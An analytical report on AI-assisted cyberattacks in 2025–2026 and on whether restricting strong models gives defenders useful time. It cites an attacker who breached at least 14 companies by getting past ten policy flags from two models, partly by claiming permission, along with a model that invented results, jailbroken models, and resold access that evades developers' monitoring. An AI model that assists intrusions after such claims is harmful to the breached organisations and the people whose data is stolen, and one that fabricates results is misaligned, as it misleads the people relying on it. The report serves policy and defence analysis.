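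These objections are stronger against the 80–90% estimate than against the claim that Claude took part. Anthropic could examine Claude's activity directly, but it had to judge how much of the campaign's work the model did and how much people did. Anthropic also benefits when people think its model is powerful, although it disclosed in the same report that the model invented results and that its safeguards failed at first.

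In another case, a much less skilled attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). The security company OALABS Research was able to study the attacker because it had a copy of their working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine breaches of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. The attacker got past all ten flags, partly by claiming to have permission. Both models date from late 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI introduced the stricter filters of summer 2026, so the case is weak evidence about current safeguards.

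### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

It is often hard to prove that an attacker used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the records of many incidents. In one case, Sophos could prove it only because the attackers had left their software on a machine it could examine. Sophos therefore thinks the real number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can document. But the same difficulty also makes it easy to blame AI for an attack that didn't involve it.

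The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) gives more detail on the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using software that lets a model run an attack with little supervision. Security professionals originally developed it to test clients' defences. The NCSC says it works faster than human attackers, searches exhaustively and costs little to run. Martin reports that it is also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. Good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

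The FBI has also confirmed that attackers use AI. Its November alert, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, is about one open-source attack tool that various groups have used since at least August. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, they stole data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies kept spreading, which illustrates that withdrawing a tool achieves little once people have downloaded it.

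The attackers' targets were probably easier than Zero Energy, which typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours, so those three hours don't show that the attackers had a better model.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. (A presidential order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The notice draws on reports to the FBI and the bureau's own investigations. It does not name the attackers or the agencies they targeted, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

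Japan has the most striking numbers but weaker evidence that AI was involved. Businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The October figure is about 52 cases a day, five times September's rate and 15 times the previous fiscal year's.

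The Japanese regulator's count covers all unauthorised access, whether or not the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI, while News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* presents AI use only as a possibility. Cheap automation could explain such a sudden rise, but so could a flaw in widely used software or companies becoming quicker to report attacks.

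| Reported activity | Evidence of AI use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's records of Claude's activity | Known; the model's share of the work is an estimate |
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | The attacker's own files | Known |
| British attacks since September 2026 | Incidents reported to the NCSC | Known in some cases; no total given |
| Campaigns in the FBI's notices | Reports and FBI investigations | Known in some cases; no total given |
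| Attacks handled by CISA | CISA's incident responses | Known in "numerous" cases |
| Japan's 830 reports in October 2026 | Timing and media accounts | Suspected for many; the number is unknown |

The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without current security fixes. The autumn reports fit that forecast better than they fit fears of new kinds of attack. On 3 November, however, Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. This doesn't necessarily contradict the NCSC's report three weeks later, because attackers could have been automating attacks on familiar weaknesses without making much use of the newly found ones.

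### Resold access

The NCSC says attackers get models cheaply by using open-weight ones or buying access through illegal resellers. A reseller holds accounts with the developer of a closed model and sells access to other people, so the developer sees the requests but not who is making them.

Underground markets also sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Restricted access, high costs and satisfaction with existing methods had held many criminals back from using AI, but researchers told Axios in July that these barriers were starting to fall.

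Developers can close a reseller's accounts, but nobody can take back a downloaded model, so better identity checks and monitoring could still slow attackers down if most of them rely on resellers. The resale market suggests that some attackers find closed models worth paying for despite the free alternatives, though some may lack the hardware or skill to run their own.

### The case for buying time

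AISI calls the lag "preparation time", a period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, which shows that the advantage was still large in July.

Defenders seem to have used the time. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely because autonomous defence systems are not yet reliable enough to trust, which is a reason to expect harm if both sides got the strongest models at once. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. That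 fits the argument that restrictions give defenders time, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt AI for unrelated reasons.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose half of the machines still exposed to a flaw get the fix every *h* months, and open-weight models catch up after *L* months. Then

share of machines fixed in time = 1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*).

The table applies this to AISI's lag, with invented values for *h*.

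| Time for half the exposed machines to get the fix | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 91% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |
| 24 months | 11% | 18% |

A head start of a few months could therefore protect most users of a browser that updates itself, but few owners of old industrial equipment. The table also overstates the protection, because it counts only the time after a fix is available, and checking and repairing a flaw can use up much of the head start.

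### The case that restrictions mainly burden defenders

Uren argues that keeping dangerous models away from malicious people is "an unwinnable battle", and that strict safeguards do little to stop ordinary hacking because it no longer requires the strongest models. Uren says governments should concentrate on improving security and prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

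The autumn attacks support the first part of this argument. If attackers are exploiting forgotten passwords and missing updates with open-weight models, restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber don't stop them, while refusals still delay defenders who lack approval. An attacker also needs only one model that doesn't refuse, whereas a company may be tied to a single supplier.

But these attacks don't show that the restrictions have failed. Restrictions on the strongest models are mainly meant to prevent attacks that weaker models can't carry out, and there is no public evidence that such attacks have become common. Uren's conclusion is also too broad. Even if open-weight models always catch up, a delay of several months can prevent harm if defenders finish important repairs in that time.

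The case for restrictions is therefore strongest for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, such as getting through Zero Energy. It is much weaker for analysing malware or finding common configuration mistakes, because attackers already have adequate tools for both. Developers could relax each limit once an open-weight model can do the same work, which would reduce the burden on defenders without giving up much protection. They would still have reason to keep some limits if their own models were much cheaper, faster or easier to misuse than the open-weight ones.

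### Evidence that could decide between them

Investigators could record which model an attacker used and how they got access to it. If nearly all attacks used open-weight models, restrictions on closed models would not be stopping those attacks, though they might have pushed attackers towards weaker tools. If a large share of attackers used resold access, that would be a reason to tighten account controls.

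The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro also makes a direct test possible. Researchers could run it on the versions of important programs that were current in April 2026, before Glasswing members began their repairs, and on the versions people use now. If it can exploit a flaw only in the old version, defenders fixed that flaw in time. If it can exploit almost as many flaws in the versions people use now, the head start helped little. To separate the effect of Glasswing from ordinary maintenance, researchers would also need to test similar programs whose makers had no early access.

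Another possible comparison is between attack records from before and after November 2026, when anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If restrictions had been holding attackers back, the later records should show more attacks that require Mythos-level ability. An increase only in attacks on familiar weaknesses would be weak evidence either way, because older models can already carry those out.

A developer with more qualified applicants than places could measure how much restrictions hinder defenders by choosing at random who gets access first. It could then compare how quickly the two groups repair flaws and contain intrusions. The larger the difference, the more restrictions would be hindering those defenders, and the stronger the case for wider access would be. The developer would also have to count misuse and stolen accounts in the early group, since early access could enable new attacks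 even if it sped up repairs.
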